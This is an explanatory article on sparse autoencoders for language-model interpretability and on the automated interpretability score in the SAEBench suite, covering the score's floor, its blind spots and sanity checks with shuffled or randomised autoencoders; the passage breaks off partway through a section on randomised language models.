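# Automated interpretability scores as benchmark targets for sparse autoencoders

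## Sparse autoencoders and the benchmarks that compare them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity from a handful of active units out of many thousands. If training goes well, each unit, or latent, responds to something a person can recognise, such as female names or a knight on a particular square of a chessboard. Researchers have proposed many SAE designs since 2023 and need a way to compare them. One common measure is the automated interpretability score, or autointerp score. A language model writes a short description of what a latent responds to, a second call to a language model predicts from the description alone where the latent will respond, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports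 it for more than 200 SAEs alongside seven other measures, and developers cite such numbers when arguing for one design over another.

### From activation vector to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activation vector. This vector has 512 entries in a small model that predicts chess moves, and thousands in large models. SAE researchers most often take it from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

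Reading an activation vector one entry at a time rarely helps, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the model represents far more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction, which works because only a few concepts are present at once. An activation vector is then roughly a sum of a few directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present, and an SAE is a way to look for those directions. The hypothesis could be wrong, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would still be worth having.

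In its basic form an SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list $h$ of latent activations, and the decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off (zero) or on to some positive degree. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the biases $b$ to make this loss small:

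$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most activations to zero. Shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so developers usually fix every direction at length one.

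In a made-up example, the activation vector is $x = (3, 4)$ and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with biases −5, −5 and 0, and the decoder's bias is zero. Before the ReLU, the latents are 3 − 5 = −2, 4 − 5 = −1, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. After it, $h = (0, 0, 5)$. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches $x$ exactly, so with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is 0 + 5 = 5. An SAE that instead activated the first two latents at strengths 3 and 4 would also reconstruct $x$ exactly, but its loss would be 7, so training favours the single diagonal latent.

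The same example shows a flaw in the L1 penalty. Lowering the diagonal latent from 5 to 4.5 raises the squared error by 0.25 but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the total loss drops to 4.75. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent is below its true value, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

The width of an SAE is its total number of latents, three in the example. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, one in the example, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Real SAEs are much wider than the vectors they rebuild. SAEBench covers widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Most work in the field uses an L0 between 20 and 200. Width can overstate how many latents an SAE uses, because some stop firing during training and never recover.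 Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents went dead without countermeasures, and 7% did in their largest SAE with them.

### Seven architectures

Most of the newer designs began as attempts to fix problems with the L1 penalty in the basic design, the ReLU SAE, whose encoder and loss are given above. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues calculates separately which latents are on and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced an SAE that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so k is only the average number of active latents per token. This SAE used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80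 for others.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes activations below it, leaves those above it unchanged, and directly penalises the number of active latents. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduces p-annealing, which keeps the ordinary encoder but changes the penalty during training. The penalty raises each activation to a power p and sums the results. Training lowers p from 1, where the sum is the L1 penalty, to 0.2, where it is close to the number of active latents.

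In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested SAEs, so that the earliest latents must reconstruct the vector without the later ones. This pushes the early latents towards general concepts and leaves specific ones to the later latents. SAEBench tests a Matryoshka SAE that selects its active latents by the BatchTopK rule.

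These designs remain in use. To avoid shrinkage, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK SAEs in its study of reasoning models. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK.

### Reconstruction as a stand-in

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so SAEs can't be checked against one. Developers have mostly compared designs on how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. They measure reconstruction either by squared error or by loss recovered, which is based on how well the model predicts the next token when the SAE's output replaces the real activation vector. A loss recovered of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means that it does no better than with a vector of zeros. Because a vector of zeros damages the model's predictions so badly, an SAE can score close to 1 and still make them much worse. The 16-million-latent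 SAE of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

An SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly at a very low L0 and still explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It could have one latent for every direction an activation vector might take, and so reconstruct every activation exactly with a single active latent per token. But its latents would amount to a lookup table of all possible inputs. Gao and colleagues had made the same point in a footnote, calling such an autoencoder "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

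Milder versions of this problem occur in ordinary SAEs. If (1, 0) in the toy example stands for "red" and (0, 1) for "triangle", the diagonal latent means "red triangle". It gives a lower loss, 5 against 7, although anyone studying the model would rather have a separate latent for each concept. Feature absorption is another example, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues observed when they trained SAEs of several widths on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words in general, including the name "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because a new latent fired on just that name. A reader who labelled the general latent "female words" would be wrong about one of the most common female words in the data. Absorption improves an SAE's reconstruction-sparsity trade-off because one fewer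 latent is active.

### Ratings of latents before 2025

Researchers who proposed new architectures knew this, and several also had people or language models rate the latents. For the Gated SAE, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues ran a blinded study of 342 latents from two language models. Raters saw the text on which each latent fired and marked it interpretable (2), maybe (1) or not (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher than latents from ReLU SAEs, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of .060. The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable but did not claim they were better.

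The JumpReLU study was larger but no more decisive. Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and gave Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents similar ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predict their activations token by token. The average correlation between predicted and true activations rose slightly from Gated to JumpReLU, but correlations varied far more among latents of the same architecture than between architectures. An SAE with random weights scored markedly worse, though still clearly above zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubted that either the human ratings or the correlations track what makes an SAE useful in practice.

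In the August 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team compared six SAE variants using Claude 3 Haiku as the predictor. In one test, the model saw two nearly identical sentences that differed in a single concept and had to pick the one on which a latent fired. In another, it had to say which of two latents a new example belonged to. Every newer variant beat the ReLU SAE, and the newer ones "perform pretty similarly". The team thought its tests were too coarse to separate them and advised choosing on other grounds, such as ease of use. It had kept the tests whose results moved with the training loss on ordinary SAEs, because it already believed that a lower loss means better latents. The tests therefore cannot serve as independent evidence for that belief.

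Not every comparison was a near-tie. Gao and colleagues used a program that needs little compute to describe each latent as a set of word patterns. The descriptions of TopK latents caught more than one and a half times as many of the true firings as those of ReLU latents, with slightly more false alarms. The gap was again between the ReLU SAE and a newer one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not test the interpretability of BatchTopK latents, but argued for it from the method's similarity to TopK.

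Ordinary language has no known list of correct features to test SAEs against, so in the p-annealing paper Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on models that predict moves in chess and Othello. In these games, a researcher can list facts about the board in advance and check whether some latent detects each one. This test is more conclusive than any rating, but it does not carry over to ordinary language.

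### SAEBench

SAEBench aims to score SAEs on properties that users care about, with one script and in one to two hours per SAE. Its SAEs cover all seven architectures and were trained on the middle layers of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with the same data in the same order. The training targeted six levels of L0 from 20 to 640. Only the TopK family hits a chosen L0 exactly, so the other architectures landed near their targets. Many of the scores depend strongly on L0, so SAEBench recommends comparing designs across a range of L0 values instead of at a single point.

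The suite has eight metrics, all reported so that higher is better:

- Loss recovered, described above, is the measure of reconstruction, and the authors plot it against L0.
- The autointerp score is the accuracy with which a language model, given only a written description of a latent, picks out the passages where it fires.
- Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier recognises a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from only the k most relevant latents, usually with k = 1.
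- Feature absorption, tested on the first letters of words, measures how far specific latents have taken over cases that belong to the general latent for a letter.
- Unlearning measures how much the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology falls when the evaluator forces related latents to negative values, subject to almost no loss on unrelated subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has mixed up two things, such as profession and gender, and measures how much it improves at profession once the evaluator switches off the latents for gender.
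- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks that switching off the latents for one category damages the classifier for that category and leaves the others alone.
- RAVEL tests whether copying latent values from one entity to another changes a single fact, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of these tasks, but the benchmark keeps those tasks for broad coverage. It does not add the eight results into a total because users want different things from an SAE, the metrics have different scales and amounts of noise, and any weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. Developers can therefore choose which scores to highlight.

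In a comment on the post that announced the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs of width 16,000 on Gemma-2-2B costs about one dollar. People therefore often have two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same width and a similar L0, and autointerp scores of, say, 0.83 and 0.80. Does the higher score show that the first SAE's latents are easier to understand, and that it will do better at finding a concept, removing knowledge or steering the model?

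## Computing the interpretability score for one autoencoder

An autointerp score such as 0.83 or 0.80 summarises 14,000 yes-or-no predictions. SAEBench picks 1,000 latents from the SAE, and a language model predicts whether each latent fires on each of 14 short texts. The latent usually doesn't fire on ten of the 14, so a model with no information about it can still get most predictions right by always answering "no".

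### Choosing the text and the latents

Karvonen and colleagues run the language model and the SAE over 2 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of academic, web, literary and conversational text, to find where each latent fires and how strongly. They cut the text into about 15,600 sequences of 128 tokens. They leave out the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a sequence, because some SAEs were not trained on them. They also trained their own SAEs on the Pile, so the test text resembles the training text. That may not be true for other people's SAEs, and the choice of text can change the score.

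SAEBench then draws 1,000 latents at random from those that are not dead. In an SAE of width 65,000, that is about 1.5% of the latents. *SAEBench* gives no cut-off for "dead" in its list of settings. *DLM-Scope* (2026) follows the same protocol for SAEs for diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over several rounds instead of working from left to right. It samples only latents that fire an estimated 15 times or more in 5 million tokens.

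OpenAI's gpt4o-mini, a small and cheap model, is both the explainer that writes the descriptions and the judge that makes the predictions. Evaluating an SAE of width 16,000 takes about nine minutes on a single graphics card.

### Writing the description

The explainer reads sequences on which the latent fired, with double angle brackets around the active tokens. Some are the sequences with the highest activations. SAEBench samples the others with probability proportional to activation, so a sequence on which the latent reaches 10 is ten times as likely to be drawn as one on which it reaches 1. The sampled sequences are included to show the explainer what else the latent responds to. If a latent fires most strongly on "Golden Gate" and more weakly on other bridges, the top sequences alone would suggest that it responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge.

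*DLM-Scope* includes the prompts it used. The explainer receives the sequences in order from strongest to weakest activation and has to summarise in one sentence what the latent fires on, covering most or all of the marked words. The prompt also tells it to pay attention to capital letters and punctuation and to avoid being "overly specific". The explainer described one latent as responding to the letters "ht" in any case, as in HTS, DHT-11 and the surname Mehta. A person skimming the same sequences could easily have taken it for a latent about physics, since its strongest example is a passage on high-temperature superconductors.

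### Testing the description

For the test, SAEBench assembles 14 sequences per latent: two with the highest activations, two drawn in proportion to activation, and ten drawn at random. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the suite, describes the test examples as held out, meaning the explainer did not see them. SAEBench shuffles the 14 sequences and removes the angle brackets. The judge reads the description and the numbered sequences, then lists the numbers of those in which it predicts the latent will fire at least once, or answers "None" if it predicts no firing.

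In a made-up example, the explainer describes a latent as "mentions of bridges", and the latent fires on sequences 2, 5, 9 and 12 of the 14 test sequences. The judge answers "2, 5, 7, 12". It misses sequence 9, which is about a viaduct, and wrongly includes sequence 7, which is about a dental bridge. It is right about three of the four active sequences and nine of the ten inactive ones, so the latent scores 12/14 = 0.857.

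Neither mistake shows that the latent is hard to understand. If the explainer had written "structures that carry a road or railway", the same judge would probably have got all 14 right. A latent's score therefore depends on the explainer and the judge as well as on the latent.

SAEBench repeats this for all 1,000 latents and averages the results. Every latent counts equally.

### The floor at 0.714

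A judge that ignores the description and always answers "None" misses all four active sequences but gets the ten inactive ones right, so it scores 10/14 ≈ 0.714 on every latent. This is the no-information baseline for SAEBench's autointerp score, though a latent can score lower if the judge answers badly.

Balanced accuracy would remove the advantage of saying no. It is the average of two shares: the share of active sequences that the judge picks and the share of inactive ones that it leaves out. With $a$ for the active sequences picked and $i$ for the inactive ones left out,

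$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a + i}{14}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{4} + \frac{i}{10}\right)$$

For the bridge latent, $a = 3$ and $i = 9$, so the score is (0.75 + 0.9)/2 = 0.825. The judge that always answers "None" scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Any other judge whose answers are unrelated to the latent also scores 0.5 on average. The table shows these cases alongside four latents for which *DLM-Scope* lists the judge's answers and the true ones.

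| Latent or judge | Active sequences found (of 4) | False alarms (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up bridge latent | 3 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.825 |
| Judge always answers "None" | 0 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| Judge picks four at random (average) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.592 | 0.500 |
| Judge picks all 14 | 4 | 10 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| Letters "ht" | 4 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Internet of Things | 3 | 0 | 0.929 | 0.875 |
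| Single-letter variables in formulas | 3 | 3 | 0.714 | 0.725 |
| Lowercase letter "e" | 4 | 10 | 0.286 | 0.500 |

The latent for single-letter variables gets the same accuracy as a judge that never read the description, although the judge found three of its four active sequences. Balanced accuracy clearly separates the two cases. The description of the "e" latent fails because it does not capture which e's activate the latent. Almost every English paragraph contains an e, so the judge picked all 14 sequences, while the latent had fired on four.

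Chanin's audit gives a typical published value. It covers an SAE of width 65,000 from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that SAEBench uses. The mean over five runs was 0.839. Three other public SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B, had means from 0.820 to 0.868. On a scale that starts at 0 this looks like a good grade. But the usable range runs from 0.714 to 1, and 0.839 lies 44% of the way up:

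$$\frac{0.839 - 0.714}{1 - 0.714} \approx 0.44$$

A mean score of 0.839 corresponds to about 2.25 wrong answers per latent, compared with four for the judge that always answers "None". The SAE that scores 0.80 has 0.42 more wrong answers per latent than the one that scores 0.83, or about two more for every five latents.

Calculating balanced accuracy requires the judge's individual answers, not just the published mean, because it depends on which kind of mistake the judge made. With four active sequences for every latent, a mean of 0.839 would equal a balanced accuracy of 0.72 if all 2.25 mistakes were missed active sequences, and 0.89 if all were false alarms.

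The mean also doesn't show how scores vary across latents. An SAE would score 0.839 if 437 of its 1,000 sampled latents had perfect descriptions and the judge answered "None" for the other 563, or if the judge made two or three mistakes on every latent. A researcher who needs a few hundred latents she can trust would much prefer the first SAE.

### Are the random sequences really inactive?

The floor of 0.714 assumes that the latent does not fire on any of the ten random sequences. Karvonen and colleagues describe these only as random sequences "from the remaining distribution". In *DLM-Scope*, the evaluators set the true labels by applying an activation threshold to every sequence, so a random sequence counts as active if the latent fires on it. All four latents in the table had exactly four active sequences, which is consistent with this assumption.

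That case will not hold for every SAE. In an SAE with an L0 of 80 and a width of 65,000, the average latent fires on 0.12% of tokens, or about 0.16 times per 128-token sequence. At the same L0 and a width of 4,000, it fires about 2.5 times per sequence. Most latents are active in fewer sequences than these averages suggest, because firings cluster and a few latents that fire very often pull up the average. Still, random sequences will contain firings much more often for a narrow or dense SAE than for a wide and sparse one. If two of the ten random sequences are active, always answering "None" scores only 8/14 = 0.571.

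The floor therefore varies with width and L0 and is highest for wide, sparse SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that autointerp scores generally rise with width and are often better at low L0. Part of that trend could come from the changing mix of active and inactive sequences. Labelling every random sequence inactive would keep the floor at 0.714, but the judge would then lose a point each time it correctly spotted the latent's concept in a random sequence, which would again happen most for latents that fire often.

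The judge is not told directly how many sequences are active. The prompt in *DLM-Scope* mentions only "several example sequences", but the sample answer that shows the format, "2, 9, 10, 12", has four numbers, which is also the usual number of active sequences. A judge that follows this pattern and has only a vague description will tend to pick about four. Four random picks score 0.592 on average, which is worse than answering "None". If the description is of some use, a rough idea of how many to pick should help.

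Changing the evaluation settings also changes the floor, which is the score a judge gets by always answering "None". *C²R* (2026), which introduces a training penalty against feature absorption, uses SAEBench's code but samples 128 latents, tests each on 15 sequences and uses GPT-5-mini as the judge. Its prompt states the total of 15 and its sample answer lists five numbers, which suggests that five of the 15 sequences are active. If so, the floor is 10/15 = 0.667, and autointerp scores from *C²R* are on a slightly different scale from scores with the default settings, although both have the same name and come from the same software.

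### What the score leaves out

The calculation uses only the latent activations, which the encoder produces, so the score doesn't depend on the decoder. Chanin confirmed that shuffling the decoder's directions among the latents, which ruins the reconstruction, leaves the autointerp score unchanged apart from noise. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to steer a model, because steering adds the decoder direction to the model's activations.

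Before sampling, a filter removes latents that are dead or fire extremely rarely. The autointerp score therefore doesn't reflect how many latents are dead, so an SAE with 90% of its latents dead could get an excellent score from the remaining 10%.

The score also doesn't depend on how often a latent fires in ordinary text. Suppose the bridge latent fires on one sequence in 1,000, and the judge performs as it did in the test, finding three quarters of the active sequences and wrongly flagging one inactive sequence in ten. Among 100,000 sequences, it would find 75 of the 100 active ones and also flag 9,990 inactive ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its picks would be correct, yet the latent's score is 0.857. One false alarm in ten sequences gives only a crude estimate, and the true rate for most latents is surely lower. But ten random sequences per latent are too few to distinguish a rate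 of 1% from a rate of 0.01%, and for a rare latent that difference determines whether the description is useful for finding the sequences where it fires.

The score can also miss cases where the description predicts that a latent fires but it does not. Suppose the bridge latent fires only on suspension bridges, but its description still says "mentions of bridges". The four active sequences all mention suspension bridges, so the judge classifies them correctly. Only a random sequence that mentions another kind of bridge could expose the problem. If one sequence in 1,000 does so, the chance that at least one of the ten random sequences will is about 1%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that maintains software for scoring descriptions, writes on its blog that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. It adds that the problem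 grows as SAEs get larger and their latents more specific.

The judge predicts only whether the latent fires somewhere in a sequence of 128 tokens, not on which token or how strongly. A latent that fires on commas in recipes can therefore get a perfect score with the description "recipes".

### Other scores built on descriptions

Karvonen and colleagues adapted SAEBench's procedure from detection scoring, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Both methods have two steps, explanation and prediction. Karvonen and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues found a correlation between language models' judgements and people's.

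One difference is probably how the active texts are chosen. EleutherAI's software draws them from different quantiles of the latent's activations, so they include weak, middling and strong activations, according to the entry for the *eleuther_fuzz* score on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. That entry describes fuzzing, a companion to detection. In SAEBench, two of the four active sequences have the strongest activations available, and the other two are skewed towards strong activations. If a latent has a clear meaning at high activations and a muddled one at low activations, SAEBench's selection will favor it.

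Besides detection, researchers use several other scores that start from a written description:

- In simulation scoring, a language model predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. The Gemini Flash test in the JumpReLU study was of this kind.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the inactive texts the marks are on random tokens.
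- In purity scoring, a language model rates texts 0, 1 or 2 for how well they match the described concept, and the score measures whether the latent's highest activations fall on the matching texts.
- In generation scoring, a language model writes new texts from the description, and the score depends on how many of them make the latent fire.

Fuzzing and simulation test individual tokens, so they would catch the comma latent that passed as "recipes". Generation scoring comes closest to testing for missed cases, because texts written about "bridges" would include some that a latent for suspension bridges ignores. EleutherAI warns, however, that the model writing the texts may overlook part of what a latent responds to. Given a broad description of a latent for "stop", it might write only sentences with "don't" and none with "won't".

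"Detection" refers to two different scores. SAEBench reports an accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how stable such scores are, reports an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen active text above a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 regardless of the share of inactive texts. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, so the bridge latent would get 0.825.

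Confusing an AUC with a SAEBench accuracy can reverse a reader's conclusion. For SAEs for Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues report a mean detection score between 0.655 and 0.688, depending on the text they used. That is well above chance for an AUC, but a SAEBench accuracy in that range would be below what a judge gets by answering "None" to everything.

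## Testing the score on shuffled and random autoencoders

A judge that ignores the descriptions scores 0.714, which is the floor. A poor SAE may score higher when the judge reads the descriptions, because a language model can find a plausible pattern in almost any set of sentences. Researchers therefore build SAEs that ought to do badly, run the usual evaluation on them, and compare their scores with those of intact SAEs. If a deliberately damaged SAE scores as well as an intact one, the score does not measure whatever they damaged.

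Other measures of interpretability have failed such checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one measure, CKNNA. Only the paper's own matching scores and the TAPAScore measure clearly separated the trained SAEs from both controls.

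### Shuffling the decoder

Chanin started from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 124.7, and made two damaged copies. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents and left the encoder unchanged. In the other, Chanin replaced all the weights with random numbers, then set one activation threshold for every latent so that L0 came to 124.5. Otherwise, a difference in score could have come from sparsity alone.

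To save compute, Chanin sampled 200 latents per run instead of 1,000 and ran each evaluation three times. The averages were:

| SAE | Autointerp | Sparse probing (k = 5) | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Trained, decoder shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random, same L0 | 0.694 | 0.744 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

The same trained SAE scores 0.820 on autointerp in Chanin's full evaluation. Chanin attributes the lower figure to the reduced set-up, but a smaller random sample should make the mean noisier, not lower, so another setting may also have differed. The three rows can still be compared because they share the same set-up.

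The shuffled SAE gets the same autointerp score because the decoder plays no part in the calculation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines a latent's score as the share of test sequences on which the judge correctly predicts whether the latent fired. The encoder alone determines when the latent fires, and the judge's prediction depends on a description that the explainer wrote from text marked with those firings. With the encoder unchanged, the score can change only through random variation in which latents the software samples and how the language model answers.

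In the toy SAE with three latents, the diagonal latent, "red triangle", responds to $x = (3, 4)$ with an activation of 5. If the shuffle gives this latent the decoder direction (1, 0), which stands for "red", it still fires on the same inputs, so the explainer still describes it as "red triangles" and the judge still predicts its activations correctly. But the decoder now returns (5, 0) instead of (3, 4), which raises the squared error from 0 to 20, and steering with this latent would push the model towards red things of every shape.

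RAVEL uses the decoder to write edited latent values back into the model, so shuffling the decoder puts the edits in the wrong directions. The RAVEL score drops to 0.290, the level of the random SAE. Sparse probing, like the autointerp score, uses only the latent activations, so shuffling the decoder changes neither score.

A high autointerp score doesn't show that an SAE is good as a whole. Researchers are unlikely to publish a shuffled SAE by accident, since its reconstruction would be terrible. A more realistic case is two SAEs with equally good encoders but decoders of different quality. They would score the same on autointerp and probing, and only a test that uses the decoder to change the model's activations would distinguish them.

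The autointerp score does separate the random SAE from the trained one. Out of 14 answers per latent, the judge made about 1.3 more mistakes on the random SAE. The random SAE's score of 0.694 is slightly below the expected floor of 0.714. At this width and L0, an average latent fires about once per 128-token sequence, so some of the ten "inactive" sequences probably contained firings, which would make the true floor lower. The random SAE in the JumpReLU study also scored badly. The score can therefore distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but it could still be useless for choosing between two trained encoders.

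Sparse probing has a different problem. Chanin points out that the random SAE scores 0.744 on it, which could easily be mistaken for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE.

### Freezing one part at random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised only one part of an SAE and trained the rest. They reasoned that the directions and firing patterns are what an SAE is supposed to learn, so a fully trained SAE should easily beat one in which either is random. They built three baselines:

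- The Frozen Decoder SAE has random directions that never change. Training adjusts the encoder.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE also starts with random directions, but they may move a little. After each training step, the software pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.
- The Frozen Encoder SAE has random encoder weights that never change. Training sets the activation thresholds and the decoder.

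Korznikov and colleagues trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. They then repeated the comparison on layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B.

The paper's autointerp test showed the judge, GPT-4o-mini, 100 sequences per latent, 50 active and 50 inactive, so always answering "None" scores 0.5, compared with 0.714 in SAEBench's test. At an L0 of 160, the judge's accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder version (the abstract gives 0.87). Each figure comes from a single run on 200 latents, so the 0.02 gap has no error bar. The Frozen Encoder SAE did far worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

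The BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 scored as follows on the other measures, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance measures reconstruction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always returning the average activation vector.

| BatchTopK SAE, L0 = 160 | Explained variance | Sparse probing (k = 1) | Sparse probing (k = 5) | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
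| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract says that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (RAVEL, 0.73 against 0.72). This is generous, because the probing figure belongs to the Frozen Decoder SAE and the RAVEL figure to the Soft-Frozen one, and no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across 30 comparisons covering three model layers and two architectures, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 and at RAVEL in 20. At layer 19 and in Llama, though, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on RAVEL, so the metric hardly distinguished them there.

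How random is a Soft-Frozen decoder? Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can't have found the model's real concepts. For a random direction in $n$ dimensions, the chance of a cosine similarity of at least $\tau$ with a given concept is at most $\exp(-n\tau^2/2)$. With $n = 2304$ and $\tau = 0.8$ that is about $10^{-320}$, and having 73,728 latents to try barely helps. But the bound concerns a cosine of 0.8 with the concept, and a direction that may turn by 37 degrees can get most of the way there. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a concept at right angles to it, training may move the latent to

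$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A Soft-Frozen latent can therefore point quite strongly at something it has learned. Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31. Explained variance then fell from 0.785 to 0.691, single-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance on those tasks survived.

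Korznikov and colleagues also have evidence that ordinary training leaves decoder directions close to where they started. After 5% of its training steps, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. In a separate experiment, they gave four SAE architectures the correct width and L0 for artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%. The directions they missed were mostly rare ones. Artificial activations have no corresponding text to describe, so this experiment is evidence about reconstruction and not about the autointerp score.

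The Soft-Frozen SAE's encoder is fully trained, and the autointerp score depends on the encoder. A score near that of an ordinary SAE is therefore roughly what one should expect, and the latents may well be as easy to understand as the judge's answers suggest. But the result does show that we can't infer from good latent descriptions that training discovered these directions in the model, an inference that papers often invite.

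The Frozen Encoder SAE also undermines galleries of example latents as evidence. If the 200 sampled latents are typical, about 22,000 latents in that SAE score above 0.7 even though their encoder weights are random, so anyone could fill several pages with high-scoring examples from it. Korznikov and colleagues show latents from the frozen SAEs with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". They call their results a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs", and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new architecture.

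### Training on a random language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models had their trained weights, some had their weights from before training, and some had weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One version of the redrawn models kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so an SAE trained on it can find only structure that comes from the text.

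They added a noise control in which a trained model received a new random vector for every token, even when the same word repeated.

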